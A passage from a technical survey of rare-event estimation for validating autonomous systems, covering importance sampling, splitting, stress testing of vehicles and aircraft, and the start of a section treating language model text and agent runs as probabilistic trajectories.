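The average of ln ℓ over such runs is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, which measures how poorly q matches the failure distribution. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that about exp(D_KL) runs are necessary and sufficient for an estimate with small relative error, provided ln ℓ stays fairly close to its average. For plain simulation, ℓ is 1/μ for every failing run, so about 1/μ runs are needed, as expected.

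The rule is exact only on a logarithmic scale. For the robot with more blocked paths and camera misses, ℓ is about 100 for a missed obstacle and 9,950 for an ignored report. The two are about equally likely under the failure distribution, so the rule gives about 990 runs. But ln ℓ varies a lot here, so the theorem's margin runs from about 100 to 10,000 runs, and the crash counts showed that 1,000 are far too few.

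*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with an exact condition. For a sequence of increasingly hard problems, in which the number of runs N may also grow, the estimate becomes accurate if and only if ℓ(τ)/N tends to zero for runs τ drawn from the failure distribution. N must therefore be much larger than ℓ for nearly all failures drawn from that distribution. For the robot, N must be well above 9,950. When the tester also makes ignored reports more common, the larger ℓ falls to about 200.

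Seeing many failures is necessary for a reliable estimate but not always sufficient. A batch of ten thousand of the robot's runs contains about 50 crashes, which would be plenty in plain simulation, but in most batches all the crashes have the same cause.

Other work uses different measures of mismatch. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates both the necessary and the sufficient number of runs to the chi-square divergence. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) derives necessary conditions that apply to any finite number of runs. For all of these results, computing the required number takes detailed knowledge of the distribution the tester is trying to learn about, a practical drawback that Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge for their own.

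### Fitting a proposal to failures

The cross-entropy method looks for a good proposal automatically. The tester chooses a family of distributions, such as Gaussians with an adjustable mean and spread, and then repeats three steps:

1. Draw runs from the current proposal.
2. Keep those that came closest to failure, and weight them.
3. Fit the family to the runs that remain.

The standard for "closest" gets stricter each round until many of the runs fail. The aim is to find the member of the family with the smallest D_KL, which also appears in Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule. Beh and colleagues prove that any proposal with a smaller D_KL than p produces failures at least as often as p does.

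A proposal that fits the failures well can still give an estimate with infinite variance. For the drone's total drift, the best-fitting Gaussian has a mean of about 47 metres and a standard deviation of about 2 metres, compared with 0 and 10 metres in real operation. Beh and colleagues show that in problems of this kind, the estimate has infinite variance if the proposal's variance is less than half the nominal variance. Here it is about a twenty-fifth. A crash with a drift of 60 metres would have a weight of about 7, compared with about 10⁻⁵ for a crash right at the wall. But drifts of 60 metres or more account for only about 0.03% of the failure probability, so missing them hardly affects the estimate.

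Beh and colleagues prove that, as failures get rarer, this kind of fit works as long as the number of runs keeps growing, however slowly, while plain simulation needs many more than 1/μ runs. They conjecture that plain simulation may still converge faster when there are enough runs for both methods to work. Their proof covers Gaussian noise and a flat boundary between safe and failing runs, and it is an open question whether the improvement extends to other shapes. The direction of the push must also become more accurate as failures get rarer, or D_KL grows without limit.

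Delecki and colleagues let the proposal depend on the state. A neural network takes the current state and outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, from which the simulator draws the next disturbance. Training maintains a collection of runs. In each round, the network generates new runs, each of which may replace an old one. A new run always replaces the old one if its weight is larger, and otherwise does so with probability equal to the new weight divided by the old. Training then adjusts the network to make the runs in the collection more likely.

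Almost all the early runs are safe and would have zero weight under a yes-or-no test for failure, so few or none would enter the collection. During training, the method therefore replaces that test with a smooth curve that gives near misses some weight. The final estimate goes back to the yes-or-no test and uses the runs from every round, each with its correct weight.

### Four simulated systems

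Delecki and colleagues tested their method on the pendulum and three larger systems: a driverless car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and a system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground. They used 10 million plain simulations to estimate the reference value for each failure probability. They compared the new method with plain simulation, a version of the cross-entropy method, and a proposal trained by reinforcement learning, giving each method ten trials of 50,000 runs on each system. The last four columns give the average size of the error relative to the reference value.

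| System | Reference μ | Steps | Plain | Cross-entropy | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.96 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Crosswalk | 5.90 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft | 2.23 × 10⁻⁵ | 40 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 | 6.59 × 10⁻⁵ | 200 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

Plain simulation does badly because 50,000 runs contain only one to three failures on average. The state-dependent method has the smallest error on every system, and the disturbances it learned make physical sense. In the F-16 tests, it increases the error in the measured roll angle just before the controller starts to pull up, which delays the pull-up, and the aircraft hits the ground. At the crosswalk, it slows the pedestrian down, which keeps them in front of the car for longer.

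On the pendulum, the cross-entropy method found only one of the two ways to fall. Its estimates were too low by a little over half, yet they varied by only about 5 percentage points across ten trials. Similar estimates across trials are therefore weak evidence that a proposal has found every way the system can fail. Reinforcement learning underestimated the risk by about 90% in both aircraft systems.

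The comparison isn't quite a fair test of cross-entropy in general, because the version in the experiment used the same distribution of disturbances in every state. It therefore couldn't push the pendulum in whichever direction it was already leaning. Much of the improvement may come from making the proposal depend on the state rather than from the new training method.

The reference values are also uncertain. The pendulum's comes from about 196 failures, so its relative standard error is 1/√196, or about 7%. A measured error of 6% is therefore indistinguishable from zero, but the errors of 53% and 81% are far too large to come from this uncertainty.

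All four failure probabilities are above 10⁻⁵, because reference values for much rarer failures would take too many simulations. Tests on rarer failures need a problem with a known answer. *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023) uses a simple runway example for which an exact formula gives a failure probability of about 4.0 × 10⁻¹³. Its proposal mixes ordinary disturbances with ones that a learned policy pushes towards failure. Ten million runs gave an estimate of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³. Plain simulation would need about 2.5 trillion runs to see one failure on average. The result is impressive, but failures are unusually easy to understand in a system with a simple formula for μ.

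### Checks that a bad proposal can pass

The most common check on importance sampling is the effective sample size. For the failing runs it is

ESS = (∑ wᵢ)² / ∑ wᵢ²

The effective sample size (ESS) equals the number of failures when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the others combined. Dividing the ESS by the number of failures gives a score between 0 and 1, which approaches 1/(1 + χ²) as the sample grows.

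The robot's misleading batch gets a perfect ESS of 5 out of 5 because all five crashes have the same weight, 0.0002, while the large-sample score is only about 4%. The formula uses only the crashes in the sample, so it can't account for any that are missing. Yang and colleagues point out that, more generally, if the sample misses a type of failure, χ² can be arbitrarily large while the measured ESS stays high. In a toy example, their proposal concentrates on one side of the failure region, and most batches severely underestimate χ² because they contain nothing from the other side. They use the ESS only to adjust their proposals for language models during training, and don't treat it as proof that a proposal is good.

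A wrong estimate can look convincing. Suppose the drone can also suffer the rare motor fault, which causes about three-quarters of its crashes. A tester who doesn't know about the fault shifts the gusts by 0.45 metres and simulates 1,000 flights. About 500 crash, with an ESS of around 160. The estimated crash probability is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, with an apparent relative error of 7%. The true probability is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, about four times as high. The estimate is too low because the 1,000 flights almost certainly include no motor fault.

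The estimated variance has the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably fall below it within a number of runs that doesn't depend on how hard the problem is. Their limit on that number is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem is mostly of conceptual interest. But they also give a practical example, in which the tester tosses a fair coin 100 times and uses weights to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The tester is estimating the total probability of all outcomes, which is 1. Over a million repetitions, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small and was misleading about the actual error.

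They propose measuring the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated batches, and suggest 0.01 as a possible threshold. This worked much better in the coin example, and they prove that the estimate can be accurate only if this share is small. They also found a case where the check fails. The proposal chooses evenly among a huge number of outcomes, one of which has just over half the true probability. Until that outcome turns up, all the weights are equal, so the largest share is small even though the estimate is about half what it should be.

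These checks can reveal a bad proposal, but they can't establish that a proposal covers every important way to fail. Arief (2025) warns in the lecture slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning* that testers may not know in practice whether their picture of the failure region is accurate. Knowledge of the system can help. For example, an engineer who knows that motors fail can include motor faults in the proposal even if no simulation has produced one.

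### Guarantees for a finite number of runs

An upper limit on μ has to allow for failures that the sample missed. One way to do this is to limit how large a weight can be. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use a defensive mixture, which draws from a riskier distribution g with probability α and from the nominal distribution p otherwise:

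q(τ) = α g(τ) + (1 − α) p(τ)

Since q(τ) is never less than (1 − α) p(τ), no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With α = 0.5, for example, the largest possible weight is 2. For a chosen error rate β, the following limit then holds with probability at least 1 − β:

μ ≤ μ̂ + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

Here V is the variance of the scores in the sample. The last term covers rare runs with large weights that the sample may have missed. The limit holds even if g is a poor choice, but it is looser. It requires independent runs, a number of runs fixed in advance, densities that the tester can compute, and a correct nominal distribution. Dietrich and colleagues apply it to starting conditions, but the same proof works for whole runs.

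The mixture has to apply to whole runs. If the tester instead decides at each step whether to draw from g or p, the cap becomes 1/(1 − α)ᵀ. With α = 0.5 and 200 steps, the cap is 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, which is too large to be useful.

Dietrich and colleagues tested their limit on a simulated quadrotor, using a million runs and an error rate of one in a million. The failure probability was about 0.0137. Their upper limit on it was 0.0138, much tighter than the 0.0143 given by an exact limit based on plain simulation. But failures in that test were common, at about 1 run in 73.

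For rare failures, the last term dominates. At 95% confidence it is about 8.6W/N. Since W is always more than 1, proving that μ is below 10⁻⁹ would take at least 8.6 billion runs, compared with 3 billion for plain simulation. The defensive mixture makes the estimate safer, but it does not reduce the number of runs needed to certify a very small risk.

A lower cap on the weights of failing runs would help. For the robot, a tester who can list every way to crash within two steps knows that no crash has a weight above 0.0198. The misleading batch of 1,000 runs then gives an upper limit of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ on the risk of a crash. This limit is correct but loose, since the actual risk is 2 × 10⁻⁶. It is still much tighter than the 3 × 10⁻³ that 1,000 plain simulation runs without a crash would give. Proving such a cap for a real system requires knowing something about all of its failures, including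 those nobody has seen.

Arief describes another approach, which replaces the failure region with a larger region that contains it. The probability of the larger region is an upper bound on μ, and a tester who only needs to show that a system is safe enough can accept some overestimation. According to the slides, the bound becomes loose when there are many random inputs, and it can be hard to guarantee that the larger region contains every failure.

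As in plain simulation, stopping when the results look good breaks any guarantee that assumes a fixed number of runs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) argues that an estimate or approximate confidence interval from a rare-event method can't certify anything without a separate bound that is valid for a finite number of runs and at every possible stopping time. When the method also has to estimate how likely different regions of inputs are, it divides the permitted chance of error between those estimates and the estimates of the failure rates. With the bound in place, importance sampling can make the test more efficient.

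A valid limit, like a clean record, still depends on the assumed disturbance distribution d. If new data show that paths become blocked twice as often as the robot's table lists, every estimate based on the old figure is about half what it should be. The tester can correct these estimates without new simulations by recomputing the weights with the new d, because the runs came from q, which hasn't changed. This works as long as q still covers the failures that matter.

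## Reaching failures in stages and searching for the likeliest one

Importance sampling works well only if the proposal covers the failures that matter, and such a proposal is hard to find for long runs. Splitting keeps the original distribution of disturbances and reaches failure in stages, by copying the runs that have already become dangerous.

The tester needs a danger score that rises as a run gets closer to failing, and a series of increasing danger levels that ends with failure itself. Let Fₖ be the set of runs whose scores reach level k. A run that reaches a high level has also reached all the lower ones, so the chain rule gives

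μ = P(F₁) P(F₂ | F₁) … P(Fₙ | Fₙ₋₁)

A failure probability of one in a million could be the product of six probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. The procedure is:

1. Simulate N runs from p(τ) and keep those that reach the first level.
2. Branch new runs from the survivors until there are N again.
3. Keep the runs that reach the next level, and repeat until the last level.

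The estimate of μ is the product of the shares that passed at each level.

Splitting dates from the Manhattan Project. *Multistability and rare spontaneous transitions in barotropic β-plane turbulence* (2020) traces it to unpublished work by John von Neumann, followed by a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris. Kahn and Harris used it to study particle transmission, according to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014). Researchers then largely forgot about it until the 1990s, when it became popular in chemistry and the study of networks. Engineers often use subset simulation, a version from 2001.

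### Six levels of one in ten

Suppose there are six levels, each with a conditional probability of 0.1, and the tester simulates 1,000 independent runs at each. The relative variance of each estimated probability is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. When errors are small and independent, the relative variances of the factors in a product approximately add, which gives 0.054 for all six levels. The square root is about 0.23, so with 6,000 runs the tester can estimate a probability of 10⁻⁶ with a relative standard error of about 23%. Plain simulation would need 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.054), or about 18.5 million runs, for the same precision.

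Using fewer levels makes each one harder to pass, but adding levels leaves fewer runs for each. For a fixed total number of runs, the same formula gives the smallest error when about one run in five passes each level. The variance is at most about 10% above its minimum for any share between 0.1 and 0.3. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) gives the same range for subset simulation. The tester doesn't need to know the levels in advance, because after each stage the program can set the next level at the score that the most dangerous 10% of runs reached.

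The number of runs needed grows slowly as failures get rarer. *SCARCE* (2026) points out that with a fixed number of runs per level, the total grows with log(1/μ), where μ is the failure probability, whereas plain simulation needs a number of runs proportional to 1/μ. But the extra levels add error, so keeping the precision constant makes the total grow with the square of the logarithm. In the idealised case, a relative error of 10% takes about 32,000 runs for a probability of 10⁻⁶ and about 73,000 for 10⁻⁹. Plain simulation would take 100 billion runs for 10⁻⁹.

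Real errors are larger because the runs aren't independent. At the second level, the 1,000 runs descend from only about 100 survivors, and by the sixth level most runs may descend from a handful of the original ones. A tester can measure the true spread by repeating the procedure from scratch several times.

### Two ways to branch a run

One way to branch a run is to save a checkpoint when it first reaches a level, then restart from there with new random numbers. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) states that the checkpoint must include everything the simulator needs to restart. If the autonomous system has a memory, the checkpoint must include it. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) describes two ways to copy the runs that reach the level. The tester can make the same number of copies of each run, or keep the total fixed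 by drawing at random from those runs.

Restarting does little good if the outcome is already settled by the time the score rises. When two aircraft are a few seconds from colliding, new random numbers will rarely change what happens. Subset simulation instead goes back and slightly changes the whole sequence of disturbances, x. It uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that generates each new sample by modifying the last one. A common form of it works as follows:

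1. Make a small random change to x, giving x′, and simulate the new run.
2. If the new run doesn't reach the current level, discard it and count the old one again.
3. Otherwise, accept x′ with probability p(x′)/p(x), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1.

If a change and its reverse are equally likely to be proposed, the chain eventually visits runs in proportion to their probability given that they reach the level. The tester doesn't need to know the probability of reaching the level because it cancels in the ratio of two runs' conditional probabilities.

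In the earlier example, a drone flies past a wall 45 metres away, and its final drift has a standard deviation of 10 metres. If the score is the final drift towards the wall, the levels can be set at 12.8, 23.3, 30.9, 37.2 and 42.6 metres. A tenth of all runs reach the first level, and a tenth of the runs that reach each level also reach the next. About a third of the runs that reach the last level hit the wall. Multiplying these fractions gives the correct probability of hitting the wall, 3.4 × 10⁻⁶.

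### When the score hides a way to fail

The simulation also has to account for the rare motor fault, which occurs in 1 flight in 100,000 but causes about three-quarters of the drone's crashes. Even if every simulated flight draws its faults afresh, 6,000 flights have only about a 6% chance of including the fault, so the estimate will usually be about a quarter of the true probability. Splitting doesn't help because the drift gives no warning of the fault. A score that included the motor's temperature might help, if motors tend to overheat before they fail.

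A danger score can also lead the search towards a less likely failure. Kanjilal and Bect construct an example with two Gaussian inputs, where the system fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The first kind of failure accounts for about 99% of the total failure probability of 3.19 × 10⁻⁵. But the danger score rises slowly with the first input until that input reaches 3.5, and steeply with the second from the start. Subset simulation therefore keeps the runs in which the second input is large and discards those heading for the more likely failure.

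They repeated the method 10,000 times, each time using 500 runs per level and about 4,500 runs in total. The average estimate was 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, almost exactly right, but most individual estimates were far too low. The typical error was a factor of about 80. As with a poor importance sampling proposal, occasional large overestimates offset the low estimates in the average.

Their remedy divides the possible inputs into groups by direction and gives each group its own levels, so that no group is eliminated early. A good division reduced the typical error to a factor of about three with a similar amount of computation. The error hardly changed when a poor division put the main failure in the same group as half of the smaller one. Kanjilal and Bect suggest that engineers choose the groups using what they know about how the system fails.

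In another example, with four equally likely kinds of failure, ordinary subset simulation lost some of them but still estimated the total failure probability μ well. An accurate estimate of μ therefore doesn't guarantee that the method has found every kind of failure.

In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, practitioners reported using techniques similar to subset simulation and Markov chain Monte Carlo. They named the large number of variables in a traffic scenario as a key limitation.

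### Following the slope towards failure

An engineer who wants to repair a system needs examples of failing runs, ideally in proportion to how often they would occur. Markov chain Monte Carlo can provide them if its last level is failure, but small random changes explore long runs very slowly. Most changes to hundreds of disturbances at once make a failing run safe again.

Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, use the simulator's gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each disturbance on the outcome. They use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows this gradient to propose large changes that are likely to be accepted. A yes-or-no test for failure has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth penalty that grows with a run's distance from failure. They also start many chains in different places because one chain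 may never cross from one kind of failure to another.

The test systems were a pendulum controlled by a neural network, a car approaching a pedestrian, and a lunar lander that estimates its position from noisy sensors. The table gives the share of samples that were failures. Particle Gibbs is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that doesn't use gradients.

| System | Samples per method | Plain simulation | Particle Gibbs | With gradients |
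|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.02% | 98% |
| Pedestrian | 20,000 | 0.05% | 17% | 78% |
| Lander | 30,000 | 0.003% | 0.024% | 16% |

For the lander, the gradient method found about 4,800 failures in 375 minutes, while plain simulation found one in 13 minutes. In the likeliest kind of hard landing, small errors early in the descent made the lander seem slightly too low. Larger errors in the other direction then stopped it from increasing its thrust at a critical moment. Some pedestrian collisions were less informative because the pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped.

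The 98% for the pendulum describes the sampler and doesn't measure how often the pendulum falls. The chain uses only ratios of densities, so it never calculates μ. The proportions of different failures in the sample can also be wrong. If five chains start among falls to the left and five among falls to the right, and none crosses over, the sample will be half left and half right whatever the true proportions are.

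The method also requires a simulator that can supply gradients. Many commercial simulators can't, and neither can a system under test that the tester can run but not inspect.

### Bridges between stages

Neural bridge sampling uses gradients and also estimates μ. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replace the hard levels of splitting with gradual ones. At stage k, they sample disturbances in proportion to

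ρₖ(x) = p(x) exp(−βₖ g(x))

where g(x) is how far the run falls short of failing, and is zero if the run fails. At the first stage β is zero, so the runs come from the nominal distribution. As β increases, safe runs become rarer, with the safest disappearing first.

Let Zₖ be the sum, or integral, of ρₖ over all runs. The failure probability is then

μ = (Z₁/Z₀) (Z₂/Z₁) … (Z_K/Z_{K−1}) × (share of failing runs at stage K)

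To estimate each ratio, the method compares runs from two neighbouring stages using a "bridge" density, the square root of ρₖ₋₁ρₖ. This works best when the two distributions overlap a lot, so a neural network learns to stretch and bend the space of disturbances to make the runs from every stage look like draws from the same Gaussian.

Sinha and colleagues compared the method with plain simulation and an adaptive form of splitting. For each problem, all the methods had the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator calls. The last three columns give the typical relative error over ten trials, calculated as the square root of the published mean-square error.

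| System | μ | Plain | Splitting | Neural bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Racing program 1 | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Racing program 2 | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Splitting did worse than plain simulation for the car on a hill, where the failures form a thin, sharply curved region that is hard to explore by small changes. The controller in this test had a formal proof of good performance, but only for a car that starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, which made failure possible.

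The rockets had to land on a pad in gusts of wind, and each run had 100 random inputs. The two racing programs had almost the same average score, 903 and 899, but the one with the higher average was two to three times as likely to have a disastrous run. The failure probabilities for the racing programs are less certain than the others because each simulation took up to a minute, so the reference values came from only 2 million runs. The errors for these programs therefore include only the variation between trials.

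### Learning to generate failures

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise step by step. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) train a diffusion model to generate sequences of disturbances that make a system fail. Their method, DiFS, doesn't need gradients from the simulator.

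The model learns to generate sequences of disturbances for a requested level of danger. In each round, it generates 10,000 sequences for levels between the current one and failure, and the simulator measures how dangerous each one is. The program then raises the current level so that only the most dangerous 30% or 50% of the new runs pass it, and trains the model on all the runs so far that are dangerous enough.

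The hardest tests were a lunar lander with 400 random inputs per run and an F-16's ground collision avoidance system with 1,200. After training, 67% of the generated lander runs and 69% of the generated F-16 runs were failures. Delecki and colleagues also collected 1,000 real failures of each system by plain simulation. Of these, 88% for the lander and 98% for the F-16 had a generated failure nearby, compared with 3% and 0.2% for adaptive stress testing, which looks for the single most likely failure.

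The lander's failure probability was about 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. Estimating it took 2 billion plain simulations, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. DiFS used only 100,000 simulations, but it had an easier task because it generated failures without estimating how likely they were. Turning its output into an estimate of μ would require an importance weight for each run, and computing that weight requires the probability density of the diffusion model's output.

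Later work applied the idea to traffic at a four-way junction. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* trains a model to generate sensor errors that cause collisions from any starting arrangement of two vehicles. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) first trained one model on traffic from several directions, but collisions with cars from the north were so much more common that they soon dominated the training data and the model missed the others. The researchers had to train a separate model for each direction.

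### Searching for the likeliest failure

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure probability. Finding any failure is often too easy to be useful. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and that no driving system could avoid every such collision. They therefore look for the failing run with the highest probability density.

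Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the likeliest failure with reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error to increase its total reward. At each step, the policy chooses a disturbance xₜ and receives a reward of log p(xₜ | sₜ), so the reward is higher for likelier disturbances. If the run ends without a failure, the policy receives a penalty, which is usually larger if the run was further from failing. For a failing run, the total reward is the log-likelihood of the disturbances, apart from any fixed bonus.

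For simulators that don't expose their internal state, Lee and colleagues had the search program choose the seeds of the random number generator and build a tree of the most promising seed sequences. They used this method to look for near mid-air collisions in prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and reported the results to its developers. A variant runs a new system alongside another and searches for situations in which only the new one fails.

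### Why the highest density isn't the failure probability

The robot's runs have ordinary probabilities, so the probability of its most likely crash at least gives a lower limit on μ. Over 100 steps, in the most likely crash, the path becomes blocked at once and the camera misses the obstacle. This crash has a probability of 10⁻⁶, but μ is 1.97 × 10⁻⁴, almost 200 times as high, because the robot can also crash at any later step.

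With continuous disturbances, the density of the most likely failure doesn't even give a lower limit on the probability of failure, and it doesn't account for how many similar runs would also fail. The most likely way for the drone to reach the wall is for all 100 gusts to push it by 0.45 metres, which lowers the log-density by about 10.1 compared with no wind. If a single gust above 5.4 standard deviations would break a rotor, the most likely failure of that kind lowers the log-density by about 14.6. The first failure is about 86 times as dense as the second, yet the two dangers have almost the same probability, about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, because the rotor can break in an equally dense way at any of the 100 steps. Ranking the two dangers by density would therefore greatly understate the risk to the rotor.

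The units can even change which run the search selects. Suppose a sensor's error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Each extra step with no error adds about 1.4 to the log-likelihood if errors are measured in metres, but subtracts about 3.2 if they are measured in centimetres. The search may therefore select a late crash with metres and an early crash with centimetres. Dividing each step's density by its highest possible value removes this effect, but the result is still not a probability.

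AST also tends to return many versions of one failure, because its objective is to find the best-scoring run and doesn't reward keeping a second kind of failure that scores slightly worse.

### Flight plans with waypoints too close together

Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested software that turns a list of waypoints into a detailed flight path. The software was part of a commercial flight management system still in development. They counted a failure when the software's reported length for a turn differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the turn's angle and radius.

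Each simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles had 12 random waypoints with random winds. An expert chose the distribution of waypoints, and the winds came from weather data. The researchers also sampled real routes from a navigation database, the developers' usual source of test cases. Each method had 5,000 runs.

| Method | Failures | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real routes | 0 | – |
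| Plain simulation | 5 | run 128 |
| Cross-entropy | 24 | run 249 |
| AST | 4,394 | run 61 |

AST found by far the most failures, but many of them, like those from the other methods, came from two identical waypoints in a row, which is possible but unlikely under the chosen distribution. Only AST found failures in which the waypoints were close together but not identical. One of these was probably more useful to the developers than many more failures from duplicate waypoints would have been. In that failure, two waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the software extended a turn about 3 nautical miles past its intended end.

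The plain simulation estimates μ at 5/5,000, or 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.03% to 0.23%. AST's failure rate of 88% is not an estimate of μ. The simulation's estimate applies only to randomly generated waypoints. If real routes had the same failure rate, there would have been less than a 1% chance of 5,000 of them passing without a failure, so the random routes were probably harder for the software.

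Moss and colleagues also report that, relative to failures from plain simulation, AST's failures had a likelihood of 13.1 and cross-entropy's had a likelihood of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹. These figures are hard to interpret because the published formula divides one average log-likelihood by another, which could hardly give a number as small as the second. If the figures are ratios of likelihoods, a factor of 13.1 is small, since each run had 48 random inputs and the densities of ordinary runs commonly differ by more than that. Plain simulation also supplied only five failures for comparison.

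### A commercial truck and a car cutting in

Earlier driving tests of AST and DiFS used simple driver models from research. Commercial driving software is more robust, so its failures are rarer and harder to find. In July 2026, Warner, Eddy and colleagues reported the first use of AST and DiFS on a commercial driving system, an autonomous truck from Torc Robotics (*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*). They treated the software as a black box and ran it in a commercial simulator.

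In the test, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway. At every step, the researchers add an error to the nearest vehicle's position as the truck perceives it. A collision with that vehicle counts as a failure. The errors are Gaussian. Lengthwise, their standard deviation is 1 metre plus 2% of the distance to the other vehicle, or 2 metres at 50 metres. Sideways, it starts at 0.2 metres and grows more slowly with distance.

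Warner and colleagues treat these numbers as an upper limit that the truck's sensors must meet, so they didn't need to measure the sensors. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This isn't quite guaranteed, because the model gives each step its own error and so doesn't allow for errors that persist from one step to the next.

They first ran 2,000 plain simulations of the commercial software, which took about 26 hours and produced no collisions. A simple driver model often used in research crashed in 40.1% of its plain simulations. They then trained AST and DiFS on 1,000 runs each and evaluated each on 300 more.

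| Method | Training runs | Evaluation runs | Collisions in evaluation | Average log-likelihood of collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | – | 2,000 | 0 | – |
| AST | 1,000 | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 1,000 | 300 | 9 runs, about 3% | −1,491 |

Both methods found collisions that plain simulation missed, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. The table leaves out the 4,500 runs used to tune AST (300 for each of 15 combinations of settings), which is more than twice the number in the plain simulation. But most of those combinations produced collisions in more than 90% of runs, so AST could probably have found its first collisions with far fewer runs.

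AST is supposed to find the most likely failure, but its collisions were much less likely than those from DiFS. Part of the gap could come from differences in how long the runs lasted before the collision, since every step adds a term to the log-likelihood. A bias to the left caused the collisions, but AST first pushed the perceived position to the right, which also made its runs less likely and didn't help cause a crash. Nearly all of its failures followed a few similar patterns.

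DiFS found only nine collisions, but they were more varied. In four of them, the truck would at some point have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared to avoid the collision, which it could not do. The researchers attribute the other five to the planning software. Another ten runs were near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding.

To make the results useful for repairs, Warner and colleagues looked for common patterns in 300 of the failures AST found. They used principal component analysis, which summarises many long sequences by the few directions in which they vary most. This gave three typical sequences of sensor errors, each of which caused collisions in every scenario the researchers tried. AST's policy also caused collisions in slightly different traffic. When the researchers moved the other vehicle's cut-in point 5 metres in either direction,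 all 100 runs in each case ended in a collision.

Despite having "importance sampling" in its title, the study doesn't weight its runs or estimate a failure probability. The 94.6% and 3% are the rates at which the two methods found collisions, and they don't measure how often the truck would crash. The only evidence about the crash rate comes from the 2,000 plain simulations. If the sensor errors follow the assumed distribution, the rule of three puts the collision probability below 0.15%, or about 1 in 670 cut-ins, with 95% confidence.

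## Measured rare events in language models and their agents

When a language model only writes text, the software running it computes every factor in p(τ). For a truck or an aircraft, some factors can only be estimated, because nobody knows exactly how often a sensor errs or a driver cuts in.

### Text as a trajectory

A language model's software draws each token at random from the probabilities that the model has just computed. By the chain rule, the probability of a text y of L tokens, given a prompt x, is

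p(y | x) = ∏ p(yₗ | x, y₁, …, yₗ₋₁), multiplied over every position l from 1 to L

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use this formula and call the sequence of tokens a trajectory. In the terms used for the robot, the state is the text so far, the model reads it without error, and the transition adds the chosen token, so only the policy factor is left. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.01 and 0.9, the probability of the four-token text is their product, 0.0009.

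These probabilities depend on the settings for the random draw. The most important setting is the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer when it is below 1. Suppose a model has two options with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares both and rescales them to add up to 1, so the less likely option falls to about 0.0001. An estimate made at one temperature can therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 at another. Someone who can see a commercial model's text but not its probabilities can still count failures, but can't compute importance weights.

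### What tools add

An agent is a language model that also uses tools, for example to run commands or read web pages. Its run alternates between what it writes and what the tools return:

p(τ) = ∏ₜ p(oₜ | o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) π(aₜ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ)

o₁ is the user's request, and each later o is a tool's response. Each action a is a piece of text, such as a command, so π is itself a product of token probabilities. The factors for the tool responses are usually unknown, since a website may be down or a colleague may have changed a file.

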